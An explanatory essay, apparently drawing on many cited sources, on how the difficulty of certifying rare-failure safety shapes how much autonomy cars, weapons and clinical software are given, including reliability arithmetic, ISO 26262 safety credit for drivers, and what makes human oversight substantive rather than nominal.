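# How Certification Gaps Shape Which Levels of Autonomy Get Deployed

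## What is a certification gap, and how could it decide how much autonomy is used?

A certification gap is the difference between what an automated system can apparently do unaided and what anyone can show it does safely enough to win approval. Such gaps can arise in aviation, driving, weapons and any other field where someone must decide whether a machine may act without a person. One possible example is the Altius, a drone made by the American defence company Anduril. It can fly a whole attack by itself, but an operator must approve or abort each strike, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, which draws this from a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive.

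That account doesn't explain why the operator is there. The military may lack proof that the drone attacks only the right targets. Commanders may want a person to decide even if they have that proof, or may think the law requires it. It is also unclear how often the operator would notice a bad target in time to stop the attack.

### Who approves a machine, and when

Certification is a formal decision, made before a system is used, that it meets stated safety or policy requirements. For cars, who makes that decision depends on the country. Europe and many other places use type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle or part design against the rules and must approve it before the maker can sell it. The United States uses self-certification, in which the carmaker declares that its vehicles meet federal standards and then sells them. NHTSA (2016), the federal road-safety regulator, told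 importers that it does not certify vehicles.

Self-certification puts even fewer barriers in front of automation than it may seem. ETSC's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*, a table from the European Transport Safety Council that covers events into mid-2025, lists European rules for both assisted and automated driving but no American federal standard for either. A missing approval can hold a product back only where approval is required, so the two systems should produce different results if approval is the deciding factor.

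The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires rigorous testing of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Unless exempt, autonomous weapons also need a senior review, in which three top Pentagon officials must approve the weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before fielding. Weapons that the military intends to use only semi-autonomously do not need the senior review.

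### Driving levels, loops and weapon categories

The usual scale for car automation runs from 0 to 5 and comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineers' association SAE International. Three of the levels matter most here.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver supervises constantly and steps in when needed. Some Level 2 cars allow hands-free driving, but the driver must still watch the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. The person may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no human within its domain because it also handles its own failures, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and stopping.

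Writers on weapons and on AI more often speak of a "loop". A human in the loop must approve each action, a human on the loop can watch and stop actions, and a human out of the loop has no part once the system is running. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the term to both aviation, where the person is there to prevent unintended harm, and autonomous weapons, where the person is there to authorise consequential acts. A person may be able to do one of these jobs and not the other.

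| Human role | What the person does | Pentagon category | Nearest driving level |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each action | Semi-autonomous weapon: engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator selected | None; no driver approves each steering correction |
| On the loop | Watches and can stop the system | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Level 2 |
| Out of the loop | Nothing, once the system is running | Autonomous weapon without such supervision | Level 4 |

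The Pentagon column follows the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, and Just Security uses nearly the same classification. The driving column fits the rows less exactly. A Level 2 driver does part of the driving as well as watching, and Level 3 falls between two rows because its user has stopped watching but must still be ready to take over.

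A human "in the loop" also has less control than the phrase may suggest, because their decision can come well before the strike and cover several targets at once. The semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target without further human help once an operator has selected it. The operator may also select a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a given model.

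Both schemes classify a system by the job they give the person. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon's definitions rest mainly on the operator's role rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. SAE's levels are "assigned, rather than measured." They express what the maker intends, and SAE holds that no complete set of tests could verify them. A maker could therefore sell much the same hardware and software as Level 2 or Level 3, depending on what it was prepared to promise about the driver's role. A lower level means more duties for the person, but it doesn't necessarily mean worse technology. If a maker is developing a Level 4 car, though, SAE counts the experimental version as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it.

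### The claim, link by link

The idea that certification gaps decide how much autonomy gets used is a causal chain:

1. Nobody can verify that the system is safe enough to act alone, often because its dangerous failures are so rare that testing would take impractically long to measure them.
2. Approval for unaided use is therefore unavailable, or costs more time and money than the organisation will spend.
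3. The organisation adds a human.
4. The system enters service at a lower formal level of autonomy than its abilities would allow.

The argument depends mostly on the step from 2 to 3, where adding a person gets a system approved even though the machine has not changed. One possible reason is safety credit, the risk reduction that a safety assessment attributes to the human. If the assessors assume that an operator will catch most of the machine's errors, the developer has less to prove about the machine itself. The other is that adding a human can put the system outside a rule's scope altogether, whether or not anyone believes that the human will catch any errors.

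*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the latter in European law. Certain rights under the General Data Protection Regulation apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". A proposed directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. This gave companies a reason to say that a system had a human in the loop without saying what the human did. The paper describes these incentives and does not count the companies that acted on them, but its argument makes the third link believable where no safety assessment is involved.

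The effect of a certification gap can also be benign, if a person stays in the loop only until there is enough evidence to trust the system. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, one participant from the energy industry wants a human in the loop at the start and expects to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grows.

A certification gap may explain why an operator was placed beside a machine, but it doesn't show that the operator is useless. The operator might do excellent work, in which case the arrangement is a sensible response to uncertainty. A law unrelated to verification might also require a human signature that is worthless. The danger comes when a certification gap adds an ineffective operator and an assessor grants safety credit for errors the operator will not catch. The approved system is then riskier than documented, and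 nobody has found out how safe the machine would have been alone.

### What should be true if the chain holds

If a certification gap is limiting autonomy, systems should be able to do more than their approved role allows. Just Security reports that this is common in weapons. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could keep pursuing a chosen target after losing their data link, but operators still flew them most of the way and gave up control only at the final dive. Unused ability is weak evidence of a certification gap, because nearly every rival explanation predicts it too and outsiders often learn about the ability from the manufacturer. Just Security warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

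Deployments should also bunch just below regulatory thresholds, such as the line between Levels 2 and 3 in driving, or the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous in American weapons, where the senior review begins. Bunching is stronger evidence than unused ability, because a technology that was merely improving would not be expected to stop at a legal threshold. But these thresholds also reflect technical differences. A Level 3 car must watch the road by itself and hand over safely when it reaches its limits, which is a harder engineering problem as well as a different legal class. EVKX's *Level 2 vs Level 3* (2026), a guide for car buyers, gives this as the reason Level 3 features usually work in narrower conditions than mature Level 2 ones.

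A European carmaker needs approval for both Level 2 driver assistance and Level 3 automated lane keeping, each under its own United Nations regulation. Its American competitor needs no federal approval for either. If American cars cluster at Level 2 just as much as European ones, a missing type approval cannot be the whole explanation.

Finally, if a certification gap is holding autonomy back, autonomy should rise when an approval route opens. Europe has opened some routes. ETSC lists the lane-keeping regulation and a separate set of rules covering three uses of fully automated vehicles. If few companies use a new route, something else was holding them back. Even if deployment rises after a rule is introduced, the rule may not be the cause. Regulators tend to write rules when a technology is nearly ready and its makers are asking for them, so the same progress may have produced both the rule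 and the product. Weapons may soon offer another test. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. Any change to the senior review would make it easier or harder to get approval for weapons autonomous enough to require it, without changing the weapons themselves.

### Rival explanations

If a certification gap is what keeps a human involved in running a system, then once there is convincing proof that the system is safe, the human should soon leave or at least move further from the controls. Under rival explanations, the human would stay even with such proof, or no such proof would be possible.

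Immature technology, meaning that the system cannot do the job alone, is the explanation hardest to tell apart from a certification gap. Just Security argues that military choice matters as much as engineering, but concedes that the policies often derive from remaining technical limits, namely unforeseen interactions with the environment, hacking by an adversary and attacks on the wrong target. SAE International likewise notes that a Level 2 feature will fail to recognise some events on the road, which is why the driver has to watch. A certification gap exists when a system seems to perform well but nobody can bound its remaining failures, so known weaknesses like these do not count as one. An outsider may see the same cautious deployment in both cases, and the best clue is whether the developer or regulator can point to particular failures or only to missing evidence.

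Cost and weak demand are commercial explanations for why a level of autonomy isn't deployed. A Level 4 car must carry out its own emergency response, so it needs equipment and engineering that a Level 2 car doesn't, and buyers may not want to pay for them. SAE International notes in a footnote that the limits on where a system operates may reflect "revenue potential and risk management strategies" rather than technology. But the cost of producing evidence for certification is part of the certification explanation, so giving up on Level 3 because the tests are too expensive is different from giving up because the sensors are.

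A company may also keep a person formally in charge to limit its own liability, so that the blame for an accident falls on that person. Certification applies before use and liability after harm, but their effects on a company's decisions are hard to separate because evidence good enough to satisfy a regulator would probably also reassure the company's lawyers. The SAE level does not settle who is liable. EVKX points out that this depends on the jurisdiction, the conditions of use and the conduct of both user and manufacturer.

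Law and doctrine can require a human for reasons unrelated to test results. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* describes a defence-surveillance case in which national law demands human responsibility for lethal decisions, so the human must do more than monitor, however capable the technology. Closing the certification gap would not change that. The United States is a less clear case. According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires manual control of them. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and officials have deliberately left "appropriate" flexible. A commander could cite that phrase to keep an operator in the loop on principle or because the test evidence was limited.

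These explanations can all be partly true of the same system. Supporting the certification claim requires cases where the approval problem determined how much autonomy was used.

### When oversight is substantive

Whatever the reason for involving a human, oversight is nominal if that person is formally responsible but lacks the means to change the outcome. Substantive oversight requires information, time, attention and authority. For example, an operator approving a drone strike needs enough information to tell a legitimate target from a mistaken one, and enough time to check before the chance to abort has passed. The operator must still be checking properly by the fiftieth request. A refusal must stop the attack without a superior's permission, and the operator must not expect punishment for being slow.

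The list is close to the one in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024), which requires causal power, epistemic access (knowing what to do and when), self-control and fitting intentions. The first two correspond to authority and information, and self-control includes staying attentive. Fitting intentions are a useful addition, because a supervisor who does not care about preventing harm will prevent little of it. The paper does not list time separately, but time deserves its own place because highly autonomous systems typically act faster than people can react, as *Human-controllable AI* (2025) observes. That paper adds that long supervision of a reliable machine dulls attention until the oversight becomes a formality. Requiring approval for every action does not solve this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls such approval the strongest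 form of control, but says it becomes rubber-stamping when decisions come fast.

Official labels do not record what the user is doing. Under the SAE definitions, a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still the "fallback-ready user", because the term describes the role that the design expects the user to fill.

The four conditions are necessary, but substantive oversight also needs evidence that the person catches errors. Wilson and colleagues want anyone who encounters the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what effect the human has and what work demonstrates it. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI outperformed the people, combining them produced worse results than using the AI alone. The studies covered many kinds of task, and the result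 may not apply to drivers or drone operators, but it is enough to put the burden of proof on whoever claims that human oversight makes a system safer. Counting how often operators overrule the machine is not sufficient proof, because an operator who rejects one strike in a thousand may have an excellent drone or may be approving strikes without checking them. To tell which, someone has to find out how many of the thousand proposed strikes were wrong, either by investigating afterward or by planting errors deliberately, and then count how many of those the operator stopped.

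## Why is high autonomy so hard to verify?

The first link in the chain is that nobody can verify the system well enough to let it act alone. Much of the difficulty is arithmetic, and it applies to any machine that seldom fails. Suppose a machine has probability p of failing in any given hour, and each hour is independent of the others. Its chance of getting through n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, a tester needs a clean run so long that a machine failing at rate p would manage it at most 5% of the time:

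(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

Civil airliners have a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, so a test would need three billion hours without one. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to complete it. The target is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years from just one of the many critical systems on board.

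Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, applied the same reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. Matching that rate at 95% confidence takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. The report's other figures, in miles, are:

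| What the test must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', with no failures during the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Actual rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

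The figure of 275 million miles is a best case because it assumes nobody dies during the test. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, detecting the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles. The human benchmark also changes over time. In 1994, the American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

### Why a software update can restart the count

Hours of operation without failure count as evidence only for the software version that was running. A fix creates a new program and may introduce a fault worse than the one it removed. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to become confident that it didn't is to run the new version for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix.

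Learned software makes verification harder. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), a study of the main functional safety standard for cars, notes that training can produce a different model even from the same data, and that a slight change to the data can rearrange the model's internal structure. Engineers therefore can't easily identify which parts an update left unchanged and reuse the old safety assessment for them. A company that ships frequent updates may never drive 275 million miles on any one version.

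### Two shortcuts that fail

Software engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) examined ways to shorten the test for a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight.

One shortcut is extrapolation. Programs usually become more reliable as testers remove bugs, so a curve fitted to the early bugs might predict when the program will be good enough. Butler and Finelli fitted such a curve to an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. According to the curve, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults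 each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Experiments cited by Littlewood and Strigini suggest that redundancy makes software more reliable, but by much less than it would if failures were independent. In this approach, separate teams write, say, three versions of a program, and the system uses the majority output. If each version failed once in a million runs and the failures were independent, at least two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Knight and Leveson, whose experiment Butler and Finelli describe, ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini say one reason is that some inputs are difficult, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

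Engineers would therefore have to measure how often the versions fail together. In a good system, shared failures are about as rare as system failures, so measuring them takes about as much testing as measuring the system's reliability directly. Butler and Finelli give an example in which a hundred years of testing would probably show no shared failure, even though the system was hundreds of times less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently. They concluded that engineers must either accept a more modest reliability target or give up measuring reliability by experiment.

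### What prior evidence can add

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them count that knowledge, though how much it helps depends on how strong the knowledge is. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if an observer with no prior opinion watches a system run for t hours without failure, the observer should give it only an even chance of lasting another t hours. To believe after a thousand-hour test that a system will probably last a million hours, the observer practically has to have believed it before the test.

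A good track record doesn't justify the confidence that an airliner needs. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an assessor who began with no opinion should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply a more careful method, conservative Bayesian inference, to driverless cars. An assessor can rarely justify a full probability distribution for the failure rate but may be able to defend a single statement, such as "I am 90% sure that this car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver." The method searches all the distributions that fit the statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. If nobody dies during the test, that worst case has just two possibilities. Either the car exactly meets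 its goal, a death rate of ε, or it is no better than the human rate, p. Each clean mile shifts the odds toward the goal. If θ is the assessor's prior confidence in the goal, then reaching 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human takes

n = ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

miles, where 19 is the odds equivalent of 95%. With θ at 90%, the answer is 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. With θ at 10%, it is 476 million.

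With this method, much of the case for safety rests on the prior rather than the road test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% might come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers could write without machine learning and verify with older techniques. This is reasonable, but to stop the car when needed, the subsystem may have to recognise the same hazards as the software it guards.

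The same calculation shows how much of the mileage still counts after an update. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million clean miles. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse can count all of them toward it. If the assessor is only 99% certain, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80% certainty it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor is now relying on an uncertain comparison between versions instead of strong confidence in the design.

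Recent work has extended these methods without removing the burden. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, keep the car the same and change only the season. In their numerical example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The target, at most one failure per thousand scenarios, is much easier to meet than human-level safety. The paper leaves software updates to future work. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that logs which record a failure but not its type, such as a false alarm or a missed hazard, can support dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

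The same arithmetic applies to flight-control software, yet regulators approve it. Littlewood and Strigini quote civil aviation guidance that set no numerical requirements for software errors, because no available method could check them with enough confidence, and relied on good development practice and documentation instead. They thought this fell far short of what was needed, but regulators' acceptance of it means that rare failures alone can't explain why high autonomy is difficult to approve. An autonomous system also tends to lack the evidence that regulators accept in place of a measured failure rate.

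### Nobody can fully specify a pedestrian

That other evidence starts from written requirements. Under ISO 26262, engineers state what a component must do, refine that into a design and then code, and check each stage against the one before. An assessor can then trace the code back to the hazard it is meant to control. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, uses similar tracing, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes how this fails for neural networks. A network's behaviour comes from its training and weights, which the requirements document doesn't specify. The paper also treats such systems as non-deterministic, which is too strong, since a network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input. However, nobody can predict that output from the requirements.

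Salay and colleagues suggest that recognising a pedestrian may be an "inherently unspecifiable" task. Rules capture only part of a category like this, so engineers use machine learning to fill in the rest from examples. But examples can't replace a specification in a safety argument. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, whereas a training set covers only the examples it contains.

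Partial specifications are possible. Salay and colleagues give the example that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. This rule can filter out some false detections, but it doesn't help with people the detector misses. The high-level requirement, "identify pedestrians", is also easy to write down and link to a hazard, but no chain of refinements connects it to the network.

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses an automated braking system to contrast ordinary code with a learned model. The braking controller is deterministic code that brakes when the detector reports a pedestrian within a set distance, and an engineer can check it completely. The detector is a learned model, and a change in clothing, lighting or weather can make the system break its safety requirement even though the controller works correctly.

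In practice, carmakers fall back on general metrics and redundancy. An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) described running several algorithms and sensors in parallel, so that all of them are very unlikely to miss the same pedestrian. This is sensible engineering, but as a safety argument it assumes that the detectors fail independently, and Knight and Leveson did not find such independence in separately written programs. A person in dark clothes on a wet night may well be hard for every camera-based detector to see.

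In late 2026 this was still an open problem. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls it the "specification bottleneck" and says safety requirements are scattered across regulations, incident reports, expert knowledge and unstated human expectations. The paper proposes using large AI models to draft requirements from these sources, then testing the drafts with formal consistency checks, empirical evidence and human review. This could save a lot of work, but someone would still have to judge whether the list of requirements was complete.

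### What formal proof can settle

Unlike testing, a proof can cover every input in a defined set. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) mentions two well-known successes, the C compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4. Both have precise specifications and machine-checked proofs.

For neural networks, the easiest property to state is robustness, for example that no small change to the pixels will change the network's answer. A network that always mistakes a certain pedestrian for a shadow would pass this test. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) contrasts robustness with what a carmaker wants, a system that detects everything that should affect the driving and nothing else. Nobody knows how to write that requirement in a formal language.

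Researchers compare their verification tools in a yearly competition. The 2025 round had eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 round again compared the tools on scalability and speed (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Faster tools will prove more properties of larger networks, but someone still has to supply the properties. *Testing Between the Test Cases* argues that the limit for driving is the "disturbance model" rather than the solver. A disturbance model is the mathematical description of how the world can alter what the car sees. Researchers can describe changes in brightness and contrast this way, but the paper finds that formal verification of end-to-end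 driving, in which one network turns sensor data into driving commands, remains largely unexplored for the disturbances that cars meet in practice.

Other researchers verify the whole loop of camera, controller and vehicle. Modelling every pixel is hard to scale, so *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses data to bound the perception errors statistically, then checks mathematically what the vehicle could do within that bound. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) replaces the perception network with a simpler probabilistic model that standard checking tools can handle. Both approaches make the proof manageable, but it then depends on how well the data capture the perception errors, which can change with the light.

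*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) instead verifies controllers in settings where the verifier has a model of the scene and of how the vehicle moves. Real roads would need further guarantees that the simulation matches reality, according to the paper. Its worst-case reasoning can also be too pessimistic and restrict a system that behaves well nearly all the time. A certification gap can therefore remain even after a sound proof, because the model may not match real roads or the worst-case assumptions may rule out any useful system.

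### Rare events, new places and adversaries

The 3/p rule assumes that the test resembles later use. Dangerous situations are often rare, so both the training data and the test miles may contain few of them. How often they occur also changes with place and season. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the "stress" that an environment puts on software. The season-change calculation is an attempt at such a prediction, and it works only when the assessor has good reason to think the new conditions are no worse.

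An adversary can make failures that were rare in testing common in use. A camouflage pattern that fools a drone might turn up by chance once in a million test images, but an enemy who discovers it will paint it on every vehicle, and even a long test without failures would have given no warning. Robustness proofs suit this problem better because they cover the worst case within a set of inputs, but the enemy can choose inputs outside that set. Verification is therefore probably harder for weapons than for cars, even if militaries demand less safety. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because commanders weigh accidents against the danger of having a less sophisticated weapon.

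### Can testers avoid driving the miles?

Simulation is the most obvious reply to the RAND figures. By 2020 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven just over 20 million real ones, according to Zhao and colleagues. The simulated total is 36 times the 275 million that RAND asked for. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and judged its basic message still valid. They found that cheap computing had mostly shifted the doubt from the amount of testing to whether the simulator is faithful and whether the test oracle, the procedure that decides if each outcome was correct, can be trusted.

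Scenario testing saves time by choosing difficult situations instead of waiting for them to occur. A related technique, importance sampling, generates dangerous events far more often than they occur on the road, then scales the results down to match their real frequency. It can find failures much faster than ordinary driving. But to turn those failures into a rate, the tester must know how common each event is, and nobody knows this for the rarest events. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need validated models or detailed data. They also cite an argument that scenario testing still needs a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop, how much risk remains and how far to trust the simulator.

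Another option is to count crashes, which are more common than deaths. Bishop (2016) proposed this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list reply to the RAND report, because seat belts and airbags will still keep many crashes from becoming fatal when no human is driving. By Bishop's reading of RAND's graph, a hundred cars could complete the test in a year by driving 10,000 miles each. They would have to drive those million miles without a crash, however, and Google's test cars had been in 11 crashes, most of them minor, in about 1.3 million miles. Showing a 20% improvement in the rate of reported crashes would take 65 million miles.

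The inference from crashes to deaths is also uncertain. An automated car might avoid most low-speed crashes but, on rare occasions, fail to detect a pedestrian while traveling at full speed. Its ratio of deaths to crashes could then be quite different from a human driver's. Crash counts can reveal a bad system early, but estimating the death rate from them still takes some judgment.

Restricting where the system operates helps most when it makes failure less harmful. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles for farms or industrial sites, where one failure per thousand miles might be tolerable. With strong prior evidence, fewer than a thousand miles without a failure would be enough. A restricted domain also has fewer kinds of objects and weather to specify. On public roads, however, narrowing the domain can increase the number of test miles required. If the death rate for human drivers on the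 chosen streets is half the average, the car has to match that lower rate, which doubles the required miles under the 3/p rule.

The remaining option is to gather evidence gradually from real use. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies, and Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme by Bishop and colleagues in which the fleet expands as it accumulates driving without incident. But developers almost always put a trained driver in the test car, and when that driver takes over, nobody sees whether the car would have crashed. Engineers can reconstruct the missing outcome in simulation, but Salako and Muhammad caution that the result depends on the model and may not be definitive. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that extrapolating from a falling number of takeovers is not a suitable basis for safety claims.

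## How does adding a human make a system easier to approve?

When a driver takes over, no one can see what the machine would have done next, but having a driver can also make the machine much easier to approve. The driver can earn the system safety credit or move it into a less strictly regulated legal category. The driver may also take the blame after an accident, which protects the machine's record and therefore its approval.

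### How ISO 26262 counts on the driver

The car safety standard ISO 26262 gives safety credit for human control through a rating called controllability. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales, each with a zero for negligible cases. Severity, from S1 to S3, measures how badly a crash would injure people. Exposure, from E1 to E4, measures how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C1, for hazards people can easily control, to C3, for hazards that are difficult or impossible to control.

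Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, and a higher level means stricter design and testing. The standard sets the levels out in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of ten gives D, nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. For a failure that could kill someone in everyday driving (S3 and E4), the level depends only on how well the driver can control it. The component must meet D if drivers would struggle to control the failure, but B is enough if the engineers can justify C1. A C2 rating means that 90% or more of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm, according to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. For C1 the figure is 99%.

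In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, a 2018 study for NHTSA, Becker, Yount and colleagues applied these ratings to a generic system that steers a car to keep it in its lane. They considered five hazards across 48 driving situations. With an attentive Level 2 driver, four of the five hazards were rated B, including steering too little and shutting off unexpectedly. With an inattentive Level 2 driver, all five were rated D, as they were for Levels 3, 4 and 5. The hazards were the same throughout, so the difference between B and D came entirely from assumptions about the driver.

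Safety credit is not automatic, even with a good driver. The fifth hazard, steering too much, was rated D even with an attentive driver. Only one combination of ratings produces a D, and it includes C3, so the analysts must have judged that drivers would struggle to correct the error however closely they watched.

Becker and colleagues split Level 2 into two categories because they doubted that drivers can always take over at once. They cite reports of drivers misusing Level 2 systems, and research suggesting that an inattentive driver needs about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, or around 10 seconds to refocus on the road. At 108 km/h, a car travels 300 metres in 10 seconds. The B ratings apply to systems whose design ensures that the driver stays engaged, but the maker still has to show that it does. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) calls controllability the critical factor in the rating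 and says it is unclear how engineers should produce evidence for the rating they choose.

A lower ISO 26262 rating reduces the work a maker must do to claim that a system meets the standard, but it is not an approval, because ISO 26262 is a voluntary industry standard. According to the Becker analysis, much of that reduction disappears once the maker promises that the driver may look away.

### What it takes to prove the credit

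Suppose a machine fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and the assessor assumes that its operator catches 99% of those failures. An accident happens only when the machine fails and the operator misses it:

accident rate = 1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million hours

By the 3/p rule, a tester needs 300,000 failure-free hours to support the machine's own failure rate, but 30 million accident-free hours to support the accident rate directly. A hundred machines running day and night would need about four months for the first test and 34 years for the second.

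The shorter test is enough only if the operator really catches 99% of failures, and that needs evidence too. The 3/p rule works for people as well as machines. To claim with 95% confidence that the operator misses fewer than one failure in a hundred, a tester needs about 300 failures, all of them caught. A machine that fails once in 100,000 hours takes 30 million hours to produce that many, which is exactly as long as the direct test. This is not a coincidence. If the machine fails at rate p and the operator catches a share c of its failures, the tester needs 3/(1 − c) failures, and each takes 1/p hours to arrive:

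3/(1 − c) × 1/p = 3 / [p(1 − c)]

The right-hand side is three divided by the accident rate, which is the length of the direct test. Splitting the claim between the machine and the operator shifts the burden of proof to an assumption about the operator but does not reduce that burden.

| Share of failures the operator catches | Accident rate | Failures needed to confirm the share, all caught | Hours to see that many failures naturally |
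|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 1 million hours | 30 | 3 million |
| 99% | 1 in 10 million hours | 300 | 30 million |
| 99.9% | 1 in 100 million hours | 3,000 | 300 million |

If the assessor assumes the operator is 99% reliable and the true figure is 90%, accidents are ten times as common as estimated in the safety case. The 300,000-hour test of the machine would not reveal this error because it does not measure the operator's reliability.

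Testers can stage failures instead of waiting for them. They could put operators through 300 in a simulator within weeks, but making the test realistic is much harder. An operator who works 2,000 hours a year with this machine would meet a dangerous failure about once in 50 years, so most operators would never see one. People tend to watch less closely when failures are rare, but an operator who meets one every hour in a simulator expects the next.

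The staged failures must also resemble the real ones. Suppose operators catch 99% of failures staged on dry roads in daylight. If half of the machine's real failures happen on wet nights, when operators catch only 81%, they catch 90% of real failures overall. A driver and a camera may well perform poorly in the same conditions, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

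The formula also leaves out accidents that the operator causes. If mistaken interventions cause one accident per million hours, the total is eleven times the documented rate, even though the operator catches 99% of the machine's failures. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes such a mistake at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The instruments did not show the cooling-water level directly, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Misled by that reading, they shut off pumps that the safety system had started automatically, and part of the core melted.

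### When a clinician changes the legal category

Safety credit requires somebody to estimate what the person contributes, but a change of legal category may not. The 21st Century Cures Act, which became US law in 2016, removed some software for clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device. Developers can sell this software without the review that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for many devices.

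FDA's latest guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out the four conditions in the Act. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Its purpose must include letting that professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

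Giving a program's recommendations to a clinician instead of the patient can therefore change whether the program is a device. A program that gives recommendations directly to patients is a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some of these products. The same program may not be a device if it gives its recommendations to a doctor who can check the reasoning.

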